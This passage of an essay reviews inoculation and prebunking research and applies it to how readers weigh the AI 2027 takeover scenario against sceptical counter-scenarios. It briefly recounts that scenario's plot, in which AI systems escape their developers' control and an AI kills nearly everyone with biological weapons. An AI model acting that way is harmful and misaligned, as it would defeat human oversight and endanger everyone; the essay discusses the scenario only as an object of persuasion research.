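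A field test on Instagram produced a bigger gain. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, aimed a campaign at 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. Its 19-second video warned about emotional manipulation, using a fake headline that linked yoga to a terrifying cancer. One to ten days later, a poll in the users' feeds asked them to identify the manipulation in another invented headline. Of the 403 people who answered in each group, 60% of those who had seen the video chose correctly, compared with 38% of the control group. In a new poll five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

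Those 21 points are hard to interpret because the poll had only one headline, which was manipulative. A user who had started to call every headline manipulative would have answered correctly. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Only people who had watched at least half the video could enter the treated group, about 1% of users answered the poll, and Instagram's advertising system does not allow true random assignment.

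Van der Linden and colleagues also acknowledge that a message can be emotionally charged without being fallacious. This matters for takeover narratives such as the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. A reader trained to spot fearmongering would probably flag the passage, but a sober account of what its writers expect would be just as frightening. The video teaches people to notice the fear but doesn't help them decide whether it is justified.

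In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 and over about three months after the European elections of June 2024. Participants watched a video about scapegoating, taking information out of context or discrediting opponents, or watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. They then rated how manipulative two kinds of statement were on a seven-point scale. Some, such as "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!", used the techniques. Others covered the same topics neutrally, for example by giving the share of Americans with a shopping addiction.

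In the control group, the scapegoating statements averaged 4.49 and their neutral counterparts 3.86. The 50-second scapegoating video widened this gap (d = 0.08), and the video about context did the same for its own statements (d = 0.10). The average viewer of the scapegoating video did better than only about 53% of the control group. The 20-second versions of both videos had no reliable effect on the gap.

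The long videos improved judgement only slightly, but general suspicion is a poor explanation for the improvement, because they raised ratings of manipulative statements and left ratings of neutral ones about the same.

One of the discrediting statements told people to distrust an economist on inflation because of a fine for reckless driving. The argument that nothing in *AI 2027* deserves attention because its authors changed their dates has a similar flaw, although a missed forecast is more relevant to a forecaster's reliability than a driving offence is to an economist's. A lesson on discrediting might help Nora recognise that flaw. It would not help her with the factory objection, which criticises the story rather than its authors and which she should take seriously.

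### Prebunks followed by a real attack

Two other large experiments came closer to McGuire's design, in that people read a prebunk and then read real misleading material.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) tested six short texts on 6,816 people. Each text warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to make climate science look disputed and climate action look useless. Each then offered a different kind of help: the scientific consensus, the trustworthiness of climate scientists, a frank account of the costs of action, moral reasons to act, pleasant feelings about acting, or advice to ask how accurate a claim is. Participants then read 20 real tweets that attacked climate science or policy.

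Without a prebunk, the tweets made people feel less positive about climate action by about a third of a standard deviation. The six texts gave almost no protection. The researchers had planned to look for effects of at least 0.20 standard deviations, and their data ruled out effects that large.

The texts seemed to give some protection at first. After the first tweet, unprepared people had become slightly less positive, while people who had read any of the six texts had not changed appreciably. By the twentieth tweet, this advantage had mostly gone. Five of the texts also increased people's motivation to resist persuasion, which Compton considers the better account of what threat does, but this did not lead to lasting resistance in this study.

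The experiment ended with a test of 20 climate headlines, half of them true. Only the text about accuracy improved discernment, by 0.17 standard deviations, and none of the six texts made people more inclined to call everything false. Unusually for such a test, some of the false headlines played down climate change and others exaggerated it, including one that said temperatures might rise by up to 20°C this century. The accuracy text made people better at rejecting the headlines that played down climate change, but had no detectable effect on how well they rejected the exaggerated ones.

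That could be chance, since the effects are small and the breakdown was exploratory. But all six texts had warned only about people who play climate change down, so readers may have become more careful only about that side's claims. A prebunk against takeover narratives might have a similarly one-sided effect. Nora would then examine *AI 2027* closely but accept an equally weak counter-scenario with less scrutiny.

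*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested issue-based prebunks on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the refutations. About 88% of participants received their material in a conversation with a chatbot, and the rest received it as an article. A control group got material on other voting topics in the same formats. Everyone then read two published articles that spread rumours, either about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls.

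People who had received a prebunk agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less on a scale from 0 to 10. About a week later, with the election over, the difference was 0.20 points among the 4,385 who came back. For comparison, Republicans had started at about 7.0 and Democrats at about 2.5. The article seemed to reduce belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot, but few people received it, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

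The prebunks also lowered belief in rumours on the other topic, which they had not mentioned, by 0.48 points. In McGuire's 1961 experiment, refutational defences gave almost no protection against new arguments, so this much transfer is striking. Linegar and colleagues interpret it as broader resistance to election misinformation.

They may be right, but every rumour in the experiment was false. A voter who had decided to dismiss all reports of trouble with elections would have given the same answers, and would also dismiss a true report of a faulty voter roll. Participants' confidence in the national vote count initially rose by 0.16 points, but that voter's confidence would have risen too. The experiment would have needed some true reports of problems to distinguish better judgement from general doubt.

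### The dispute over discernment

The objection that prebunking produces only doubt is most closely associated with *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023). They reanalysed data from five earlier studies of two online games, Bad News and Go Viral!, which expose players to misinformation techniques. The original researchers had mostly compared average ratings before and after play, whereas Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used curves of hits against false alarms. (They count calling a true item true as a hit, the reverse of the definition above, but d′ comes out the same.) When the true and false items were comparable, players had become no better at telling them apart, but more likely to call any item false.

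Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that general doubt could do real harm, because failing to believe something true is sometimes worse than believing something false. In their example, a person who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may endanger others, while most people who believe a false story about phone masts do little damage. Similarly, a reader who dismisses a correct warning about AI could lose more than one who worries for a while about an incorrect one, although false alarms also do harm if governments act on them.

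*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) tested the same question on new data. Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated an earlier experiment on Bad News, with a total of 353 participants. The original experiment had used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, too few to reveal much about false alarms. The students used 24 false and eight true. Participants rated the tweets, played either Bad News or Tetris, and then rated the tweets again.

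Among people who played Bad News, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, which confirmed the original finding, but belief in the true tweets also fell, by 0.51. The area under the curve, which measures how well people tell true tweets from false ones, did not change. The researchers calculated that the data favoured no effect on discernment over some effect by about eight to one.

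The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues, who defend prebunking, suggests that this general scepticism may come from the design of the studies, since people can grow more sceptical when most of the items they see are false. Three-quarters of the tweets shown to the students were false, so participants had good reason to become suspicious. Yet the Tetris players saw the same mix and became only slightly more sceptical the second time. The mix alone can't explain the difference between the groups, though the prebunking game may have made its players more sensitive to it.

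*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest reply to the critics. It applied signal detection methods to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, far more data than the critics had, and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical or more credulous overall. This finding fits the results of the European videos and a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, cited by Biddlestone and colleagues, which put the average improvement in discernment at d = 0.20.

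However, as Stafford points out, all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. He worries that experiments from one group may share a weakness, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot once people know the signs. If so, adding more such experiments would make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate. He has no particular flaw in mind, and he praises the open data and code.

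The results of the five large experiments above also differ by author. Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist and co-author of the meta-analysis, co-wrote the four that reported clear benefits. A separate team in Geneva and Basel ran the climate study, which found almost no benefit. That difference may have other causes, since the climate team used plain text and had people read 20 hostile messages in a row. Authorship also can't explain the whole dispute, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reached their unfavourable result by reanalysing the promoters' own experiments.

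Other evidence suggests that the benefit depends on whether people are thinking about accuracy when they meet a claim. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2024 that inoculation against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt, a short request to consider whether a claim is true. In the climate study, too, only the text about accuracy improved discernment. Without a reminder to consider what is true, learning about manipulation techniques may just make people wary.

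Pennycook also co-wrote *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), an experiment whose title states its conclusion. It addresses a gap in earlier work, which is that people who have learned a technique can usually identify it when a researcher asks them to, but may not notice it while scrolling. Someone reading a long story for pleasure is probably in a similar position, because nobody asks them which technique the author is using.

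The studies make it likely that prebunking can improve discernment a little, at least when people know they are supposed to be judging what they see. They also show that it sometimes produces only general doubt. Either effect could cause a fall in belief in false claims, and many prebunking studies were designed to detect only that fall.

### The playbook experiment

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), who are outside the group that promotes inoculation, designed the experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* with this dispute in mind. They first used a language model to label the persuasive strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 categories. Appeals to authority appeared in about 65% of the claims and appeals to fear in 30%. Vivid imagery was another category, but the experiment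 did not separately test the effect of warning people about it.

They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. Some read the playbook, which described the 13 groups and how often each one occurs, and practised spotting the strategies in three claims. Others read the playbook plus a reminder that a persuasive strategy concerns "how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true". The other participants got the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt, or nothing. Everyone rated how believable they found 20 claims about recent events, of which seven were true and the rest were false claims written by GPT-4o.

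The main outcome was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims on a seven-point scale. The playbook with the reminder widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). It widened the gap by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and by 0.04 points on claims about familiar ones.

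Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09. The small gain came from lower belief in false claims, so the playbook did not produce the general doubt that the Victoria students had found. The area under the curve, which is the chance of rating a true claim above a false one, rose from 76% to 80%. If impressions follow bell curves, d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.2.

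The result for unfamiliar topics is promising but fragile. Guo and colleagues planned the test in advance, which makes a fluke less likely, but the interval nearly reaches zero. People rated their familiarity after the briefing, which might have affected those ratings. Of those assigned to a playbook, 15% dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so the people who finished may have been more motivated.

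The result, if it holds up, makes sense because people who don't know the facts can't check a claim against them and have to rely on how it is presented. Most readers of *AI 2027* are in this position, since few of them know much about training AI systems or converting factories. The technique-based warning about vivid detail would then be most likely to work on someone like Nora. It would also be riskiest for her, because she has little other knowledge to correct herself with if she applies it too broadly.

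### Why persuasive technique does not prove falsehood

The reason for the reminder is that a strategy counts against a claim only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones. If 30% of both false and true claims appeal to fear, noticing the appeal doesn't help a reader tell them apart. If 30% of false claims but only 15% of true ones do, noticing it doubles the odds that a claim is false. The playbook's percentages don't show which is the case, because they describe claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, of which they rated only about 4% true.

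The evidence that people need the reminder is weaker than the argument for it. Guo and colleagues also tested the briefings on language models acting as survey respondents. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the playbook without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. Adding the reminder raised its ratings of true claims and lowered its ratings of false ones. But GPT-4o-mini avoided this problem without the reminder, as did the human participants, whose belief in true claims held steady with or without it.

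The reminder would still be worth adding to any warning about AI scenarios. Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it readable, but this didn't make the underlying forecast any better or worse. Readers who find the forecast more or less convincing because it is gripping are mistakenly judging his prose instead.

### Accounts of the future have no answer key

All these measures of discernment depend on the researchers knowing the right answers. Guo and colleagues took their true claims from news outlets and official sources. Biddlestone and colleagues wrote some statements to be manipulative and others to be neutral. Nobody can yet sort accounts of the 2030s in this way, so researchers can't count hits and false alarms. If a warning about vivid detail lowers Nora's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover from 30% to 20%, they can't tell from the new estimate whether she corrected for the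 pull of a good story or talked herself out of a sound worry.

Even a provisional answer key would be unreliable. A researcher who marked *AI 2027*'s fast timeline as false in early 2026 would have had to reconsider by November, when its authors had moved their forecasts earlier again.

Researchers could still test whether readers recognise a technique, because a passage either uses it or doesn't. But Nora might find every vivid detail in both *AI 2027* and a counter-scenario and be no closer to knowing which is more accurate. The test items in these experiments were also mostly a sentence or two long, whereas a scenario is a long chain of claims, some much stronger than others, so it would be a poor judgement to call a whole scenario true or false even if someone had the answers.

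Not knowing which account is right also affects who can justify writing a prebunk. Researchers who study election rumours can justify warning people about one side because they have checked the facts. With rival AI futures, anyone who writes a warning has to choose a side before the facts are known. A sceptic could prebunk *AI 2027*, its authors could prebunk the sceptic's counter-scenario, and both messages might produce resistance, although the two accounts cannot both be right.

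## When a counter-scenario works as an inoculation

Someone who writes a counter-scenario may only want to tell a more likely story. But if Nora reads it before *AI 2027*, it could also prepare her to resist the takeover narrative, much as a prebunk would. Inoculation theory predicts this if five things are true:

1. Nora already holds a view that the first account can protect.
2. The first account states the argument for takeover.
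3. Nora sees that argument answered.
4. She expects to meet it again.
5. The later account persuades by arguments that the answers address.

An experimenter can arrange most of these conditions in a laboratory, but any of them may fail when someone just happens to read a story.

### How well the premises hold

Nora has no settled view to protect, but that may matter less than McGuire thought. *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 experiment by M. L. M. Wood with 558 people who supported, opposed or had no opinion on agricultural biotechnology. Some read a message that raised and refuted three objections to the technology. After a later attack on it, they viewed it more favourably than people who had read nothing beforehand, by about the same amount whatever their initial opinion.

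However, Wood compared attitudes before the message with attitudes after the attack, so the message may simply have persuaded the neutral readers, and the attack may then have pushed everyone back by the same amount. Compton and colleagues accept that one can see such messages as ordinary two-sided persuasion. Wood found that threat rose among neutral and opposed readers, but Ivanov and colleagues later found no such rise, so it isn't clear what protects these readers. Perhaps the first half of a counter-scenario could give Nora a view and the second half could defend it.

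A warning can protect people more when it also answers the specific argument. The same review describes an experiment with 2,167 people on a petition in which 31,000 supposed scientists denied human-caused global warming. A short message warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics and added that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. A longer message also pointed out that some signatures were fake, including those of the Spice Girls, and that 31,000 is about 0.3% of American science graduates. The short message protected people's beliefs about the scientific consensus with an effect of d = 0.33, and the longer one with d = 0.75.

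In a related experiment, John Cook and colleagues also used that petition as the attack, but their inoculation message explained the general trick of using fake experts without mentioning the petition. This also worked. So the reader needs an answer that fits the argument, even if she hasn't seen the argument in that exact form.

The case for AI takeover contains no obvious falsehood to expose, like the fake Spice Girls signatures on the Oregon climate petition. Any answer has to rest on estimates that informed people dispute, so a reader may not find it convincing. If so, the counter-scenario has introduced the reader to the case for takeover without providing a rebuttal they believe.

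Whether the reader expects to meet the argument again depends largely on whether the counter-scenario openly replies to *AI 2027*, since she won't learn from a standalone story that the other one exists. The week between her two readings shouldn't be a problem. When Maertens and colleagues repeated the petition experiment with a week's delay, a plain statement of the consensus lost about half its effect, while the inoculation message lost no measurable amount.

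The last premise is the shakiest. Compton and colleagues describe an "umbrella" of protection that extends to arguments the message never raised, and cite a study in which a general message about vaccines protected attitudes to the HPV vaccine as well as a message about that vaccine did. But *Fighting fire with fire* cites evidence that reducing belief in one conspiracy theory does not always reduce belief in others. McGuire's own results were mixed. Refutational defences protected well against new arguments in two studies that left days between defence and attack, but hardly at all in the 1961 experiment, which put both in one sitting. Nora's readings are a week apart, so her case is closer to the first two studies, but a writer who wants to protect readers against *AI 2027* would still be unwise to answer one step and rely on that to protect them against the rest.

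### Four ways to write the same step

Almost everything in *AI 2027* depends on AI systems speeding up AI research. Below are four invented passages about that step, which satisfy the premises to very different degrees. The first comes from a rival story that never mentions takeover:

> By the summer of 2027 Agent-3 writes nearly all of OpenBrain's code. The researchers spend their mornings reading results and their afternoons arguing over who gets the chips next. The new models are better than last year's, but the company's biggest customer, an insurer, is still rewriting its claims forms so that it can use the models.

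This is a supportive defence. Nora could finish it thinking that automated research is rather dull, without learning that anyone expects otherwise, so she would have no objection to practise answering and no reason to expect one. If she behaves like McGuire's students, her estimate of the chance of takeover will fall now, then rise most of the way back once she reads *AI 2027*. The defence might work better for a reader who follows AI news, since McGuire expected one-sided reasons to be more useful to people who know that their view is contested.

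A refutational version names the steps towards takeover and answers them:

> People at OpenBrain had expected that Agent-3 would build Agent-4 that summer, Agent-4 would build something nobody could understand, and the company would lose control before it knew it had a problem. Agent-3 did write code thirty times as fast as the staff, but coding had been only half the work. The other half was waiting for experiments, which took as long as ever. Research went about twice as fast, which left time to check each model before building the next.

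Nora can check this answer with a little arithmetic. If coding takes up a share *p* of research time and becomes thirty times faster while everything else stays the same, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/30)

When *p* is one half, the factor is 1.94. *AI 2027* has research going four times as fast at the corresponding point, which in this simple model requires *p* to be about 0.78. So as she reads the takeover narrative, she can ask whether coding is half of AI research or more than three-quarters of it. She may also object that better code could reduce the resources experiments need, in which case the formula's result is too low.

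A counter-scenario's answer doesn't have to be right to protect the reader. METR's November estimate already puts Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, so a story in which research gets no faster than that in 2027 could look wrong within months. Until then, it might make readers as resistant as a correct answer would.

Here is a caricature:

> In June the prophets of doom announced that the computer would wake up on Friday, build a bigger computer over the weekend and kill everybody by Monday. Agent-3 spent the weekend trying to connect to a printer. On Monday the prophets moved the date to August.

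This has the form of a refutational defence, with an argument and a reply, but the joke about the printer doesn't answer *AI 2027*. In that scenario, research speeds up over nearly two years, and nothing depends on a computer waking up.

Finally, a writer could give both futures at full strength:

> The board had two forecasts. In one, Agent-3's code would shorten every stage of the work, better methods would cut the computing each experiment needed, and by September the company would do a year's research in a week. In the other, the supply of chips would limit progress, and faster code would only lengthen the queue for them. Both forecasts fitted the company's records so far. The board asked which month's figures would first distinguish them.

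Nora sees the argument for takeover but no refutation of it, so the theory gives little reason to expect resistance. Presenting two sides as equals can still change what people believe. In the climate experiments, it made people underestimate how much scientists agree. AI forecasters really are divided, so a reader who came away thinking that would be correct. Nora might then respond to *AI 2027* almost as much as someone who had read nothing, and an experimenter looking for resistance would count the passage as a failure, even though she would also know which figures to watch.

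### Weakened arguments and weak ones

Inoculation researchers use the term "weakened" arguments, so it is easy to confuse a caricature with a refutational passage. McGuire's defences weakened real objections by answering them, and the answers still applied when the attack developed the same objections at greater length. The argument about the computer waking up on Friday is a caricature that was weak before anyone replied to it, so refuting it does not weaken the serious argument.

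In *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), a blog post he wrote years before he worked on *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander fears that a caricature gives far too much protection. If protection comes only from having the right answer, a caricature should give hardly any.

Alexander's main example is homeopathy. Dozens of studies have supported it, including large double-blind trials, and working out what is wrong with them takes some care. Yet people who have never been tempted to believe in homeopathy like to say that no study has ever supported it. Skipping the work does no harm in this case, because homeopathy doesn't work and a closer look would waste most people's time. But Alexander worries that people who rehearse easy cases over and over come to think that all false beliefs are obvious, that their own side's claims need no checking, and that anyone who asks them to be open-minded has a hidden motive.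 Then they treat difficult questions the same way.

He connects this to inoculation with the example of a Christian who hears that Jesus was just a copy of the god Mithras. The Christian looks it up, finds that it isn't true, and becomes more sceptical of the next argument against his faith, however good it is.

In McGuire's terms, the Christian has produced his own refutation. But the facts about Mithras won't help him with, say, the problem of evil. His low opinion of the people who make such arguments does carry over, and it makes him resist their good arguments as well as their bad ones. Nora might similarly open *AI 2027* after the caricature, recognise the people with the printer, and read the rest with a low opinion of them.

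She might also notice that the story is nothing like what she was told, and trust the sceptic less. That comparison is valuable, but many readers never get to make it. The caricature probably does the most harm to people who read it and then decide they don't need to read *AI 2027*.

Alexander argues from examples, not data. Banas and Rains lend his fear some support with their finding that inoculated people resisted new arguments about as well as ones the inoculation had already refuted. If people resist arguments that nobody has answered for them, part of their resistance must come from something other than an answer to the particular argument, and that part may not depend on how good the argument is. But the messages in those experiments mostly raised objections that an opponent might really make, so the finding doesn't show what effect silly objections would have.

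A direct test would give one group a foolish argument with its refutation, a second group a serious argument with its refutation, and a control group neither. It would then show everyone a good argument that is new to them. On Alexander's account, this argument would persuade the first group less than the control group. He doubts that reading about creationism affects how people judge dispassionate disputes, such as those between theories of cosmology, but the dispute over AI takeover is much less dispassionate.

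### Why a story may get past the answers

Suppose Nora has read the refutational passage and remembers the point about coding. She could still read *AI 2027* without using it. According to *Competing with big business* (Scully, Brennan and colleagues, 2017), people who are deeply engaged in a story respond to it more emotionally and argue with it less. By the time someone leaks the safety team's memo, Nora wants to know how the committee will vote. To object that coding is only half of research, she would have to stop and notice that events some pages earlier had assumed otherwise. Research goes four times as fast in the story, and nobody has to persuade her that it would.

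Parker, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Protective Message Strategies Against Binge Drinking Among College Students*, compared stories and arguments, both as protection against a persuasive message and as the persuasive message itself. They recruited 135 students at three American universities. A week after an initial questionnaire, each student saw an inoculation message, a story or a control message. A week later, each saw either a story or an argument in favour of binge drinking.

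The stories in favour of binge drinking weakened the students' disapproval more than the arguments did. The inoculation message protected that disapproval better than either the control message or the protective story, and the protective story did not do reliably better than the control. With only about 22 students in each combination, the experiment was too small to show reliably whether inoculation works less well against a story than against an argument.

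A rebuttal read in advance can still work against a long and vivid attack. In *Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda*, Bessarabova, Banas and colleagues (2024) gave 319 students in the United States and Finland a single page to read. Some read a page disputing the claim that the American government organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the others read about the history of sushi. Everyone then watched 30 minutes of *Loose Change*, a film that argues for the conspiracy.

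Students who had read the refutation were less favourable to the film's position. The correlation was −0.21, which converts to a d of about 0.43, the same as the average across Banas and Rains's experiments. A small part of the effect came from the students' stronger motivation to defend their existing views, which gives some support to the newer account of threat. But *Loose Change* makes its claims openly, so viewers can tell when an answer applies, and the students watched it directly after reading the page. Nora, by contrast, would have to recognise an unstated assumption a week later.

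The tone of the answer may matter too. In an experiment by Robin Nabi that Compton and colleagues describe, 127 supporters of medical research on animals watched an emotional video against it. Those whose preparation had kept the same emotional intensity from objection to refutation scored 4.84 for support afterwards, compared with 4.50 when the intensity had varied and 4.45 without preparation. The gap between 4.84 and 4.45 is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. A counter-scenario that describes a laboratory losing control in frightening detail might therefore protect less well if its reply is formulaic than if the reply is equally vivid.

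### Can a story protect its readers?

Replying to a story with another story seems to have an advantage, because a story may get readers to accept a refutation that they would otherwise have argued with. But McGuire wanted people to argue, and a reader who has simply enjoyed a counter-scenario has had little practice at it. Compton and Mason, who have surveyed the use of narrative in inoculation research, say that whether stories help or hurt when they serve as the inoculation is one of the biggest lingering questions.

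Zhang and Schmierbach (2025), in *Comparing the efficacy of narrative and didactic inoculation*, tested stories against plain explanation. They randomly assigned 296 American adults to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of a web page about fake experts who spread misleading claims about climate change. One version was a plain explanation, and the other two were stories, one about a character who was deceived and one about a character who spotted the deception. The fourth group read about digital privacy. Everyone then saw a social media post and a petition website in which supposed climate experts denied human-caused climate change and called for more oil drilling.

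The plain explanation produced more threat than the stories did, the opposite of what Zhang and Schmierbach had expected. It averaged 5.58, compared with 4.92 for the story with the successful character and 4.95 for the one with the unsuccessful character, though the latter difference just missed statistical significance. They suggest that people who read about someone else being fooled may conclude that other people are the gullible ones.

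This extra threat did not lead to resistance. The four groups did not differ reliably in how much they argued against the petition, how credible they found it, how much they believed climate misinformation or whether they would share it. The plain explanation did no better than the page about privacy, so the experiment can't show that stories protect worse than explanations.

People's prior views made a much larger difference. Average belief in the misinformation was 1.88 among people concerned about climate change and 3.99 among those who weren't. Many in the concerned group had almost no belief to lose, which would make any protection hard to detect. The sample was probably big enough to detect an inoculation effect of average size, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. AI takeover may be a better subject for such a test if fewer people have made up their minds about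 it.

Scully and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a different mixture. They played 6,000 Australian adults mock radio interviews about taxes on alcohol or sugary drinks, or about bans on sports sponsorship by the drinks' makers. In every version except the control, a health advocate argued for the policy for about three minutes. Some people also heard the advocate refute the industry's objections, others heard a mother describe her efforts to protect her teenage daughter, and others heard both. About two weeks later, 3,285 of the 6,000 came back and listened to an industry spokesperson.

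The mother's story and the refutations each made people more resistant than the control group. The version that combined them did not, even though it contained everything in the other two. It was also the longest, at about six minutes, so listeners may have lost interest.

The mother's story came with arguments, but the protective story in the binge-drinking experiment did not. That might explain why only the mother's story protected, though the subjects and formats also differed. A counter-scenario could also combine story and argument by stating its reasons between episodes, as the refutational passage does with the point that coding was only half the work.

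Stories might also be good at teaching people to avoid the conjunction fallacy, as Nora needs to. This is the mistake of judging a detailed claim more likely than a simpler one that it contains. Zhang and Schmierbach cite a 2023 experiment by Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and van der Linden in which a narrative warning about the fallacy made people less prone to it and, as a result, less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The lesson would also apply to the counter-scenario that taught it, since that is a detailed story too.

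### The takeover narrative as the inoculation

The five premises don't specify which account is true or which must come first. *AI 2027* satisfies several of them rather well. It accounts for bottlenecks by having Agent-3 only quadruple the rate of progress. A reader who starts there has seen the sceptic's objection and a number meant to allow for it. When researchers in a counter-scenario queue for chips, she can reply that the forecast already includes such delays. The passage on car factories prepares her in the same way.

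This preparation should be weaker against a counter-scenario in which insurers and ministries take years to change their forms, because an answer about how fast a superintelligence could convert a factory covers only part of that objection. The sceptic therefore has good reason to build a counter-scenario around the slow adoption of AI by ordinary organisations, which is also central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

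The race ending also comes close to caricaturing sceptics, so Alexander's worry about easy targets applies to the story he helped to write. The people who mock safety researchers turn out to be wrong and die with everyone else. A reader who has met no other sceptics may later assume that Narayanan and Kapoor are like them.

A message given beforehand might keep the first account from having this effect. John Banas and Gregory Miller tested something similar in a 2013 experiment, which Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues (2020) describe in *Inoculation Theory Quick Look*, a briefing for American military planners. One page of refutation made a 40-minute clip from a film about the September 11 conspiracy theory less persuasive. Before reading such a page, some participants got a message that explained how inoculation works and asked them to consider both sides of an issue and think for themselves.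 Banas and Miller called this a metainoculation. The refutation protected these participants less, even though the message rebutted nothing on the page. Bessarabova and colleagues later used the same refutation and found an effect of d = 0.43, which gives a rough idea of how much it protected people without the metainoculation.

A note like this at the front of whichever account Nora reads first might make her fairer to the second. But in Banas and Miller's experiment the refutations were sound and the film was not, so the advice to think for themselves left people less resistant to a false claim. It made them more open to the film without helping them judge it. Nora might likewise listen more carefully to both the good argument about factories and the bad one about dates. A sceptic would gain by putting the note at the front of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo by putting it at the front of the counter-scenario,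 whichever of them is right.

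## Whether it matters which account is read first

A perfectly rational reader would reach the same opinion whichever account they read first. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, and it provides a benchmark for judging how real readers behave.

### A reader who updates by Bayes' rule

Suppose Nora initially gives an AI takeover a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, each text multiplies her odds by how likely she would be to meet its evidence if a takeover were coming, divided by how likely she would be to meet it if not. Say the takeover narrative doubles her odds and the counter-scenario halves them.

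A reader who starts at 20% ends at 20% in either order, because the takeover narrative doubles her odds and the counter-scenario halves them. In between, she is at 33% if she reads the takeover narrative first and 11% if she reads the counter-scenario first.

The counter-scenario lowers Nora's estimate by 13 percentage points when she reads it second but by only 9 when she reads it first, even though she gives it the same weight both times. An experimenter who measured resistance in percentage points would wrongly conclude that the takeover narrative had made her easier to persuade.

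So far the two texts have given her separate evidence, but real texts overlap. *AI 2027* admits that nobody has ever converted factories as fast as its story requires, and a sceptic would make the same point. Suppose this point alone halves the odds of a takeover and is the only evidence in the counter-scenario. The takeover narrative includes it too, along with other reasons that multiply the odds by four, so the narrative as a whole doubles them.

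A reader who starts with the takeover narrative goes to 33% and then stays there, because the counter-scenario tells her nothing new. A reader who starts with the counter-scenario drops to 11%, then rises to 33% when she meets the other reasons. The order still makes no difference to where they finish. In general,

P(takeover | A and B) = P(takeover) × P(A and B | takeover) / P(A and B)

and "A and B" is the same evidence as "B and A".

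In the first order, the counter-scenario doesn't change Nora's view. An experimenter would record complete resistance, but she has only declined to count the same point twice. Inoculation researchers usually compare a reader like her with an unprepared one, which can't distinguish this from stubbornness. Testing both orders helps, because a reader who is only avoiding double counting will end up with the same view whichever account comes first.

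There is an exception for evidence that leaves the reader unsure what it has established. Let E be the claim that AI research speeds up several times over once AI systems do the coding. Neither text can prove or disprove E, but each leaves Nora more or less confident of it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases:

new P(takeover) = q × P(takeover | E) + (1 − q) × P(takeover | not E)

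where q is her new confidence in E. Say she thinks a takeover is 40% likely if E is true and 10% likely if it is false. She begins one-third confident of E, which gives her the usual 20%. The takeover narrative leaves her 60% confident of E, and the counter-scenario leaves her 10% confident, whichever she reads first. Then she ends at 13% if the counter-scenario comes last and at 28% if the takeover narrative does. The last text wins outright, because each one replaces the value of q that the other left behind.

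The order effect disappears if each text multiplies her odds on E by a fixed factor. The takeover narrative raised her from one-third to 60%, which triples those odds, and the counter-scenario lowered her from one-third to 10%, which multiplies them by two-ninths. If she applies both factors, she ends 25% confident of E and 17.5% confident of a takeover, in either order. So a careful reader should ask how far each text ought to shift the view she already had. If she only asks how confident she feels after finishing a text, she may be forgetting the other one.

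### Primacy, recency and the vaporizer trial

Psychologists call it primacy when the first of two opposed messages has more influence, and recency when the last one does. After the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale looked for a general rule about which message has more influence. According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither.

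In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing could explain much of this disagreement. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcripts of a court case over a defective vaporizer, putting the plaintiff's material in one block and the defence's in another. They varied which block came first, how long people waited between the blocks, and how long people waited after the second block before giving their opinion.

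| Delay between the two sides | Delay before giving an opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |
| One week | One week | No clear order effect |

Miller and Campbell reasoned from the fact that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. If a week separates the two sides and people answer right after the second, the first side has faded and the second is still fresh. If the sides come back to back and people answer a week later, both have had almost the same time to fade, so any lasting advantage from coming first can show.

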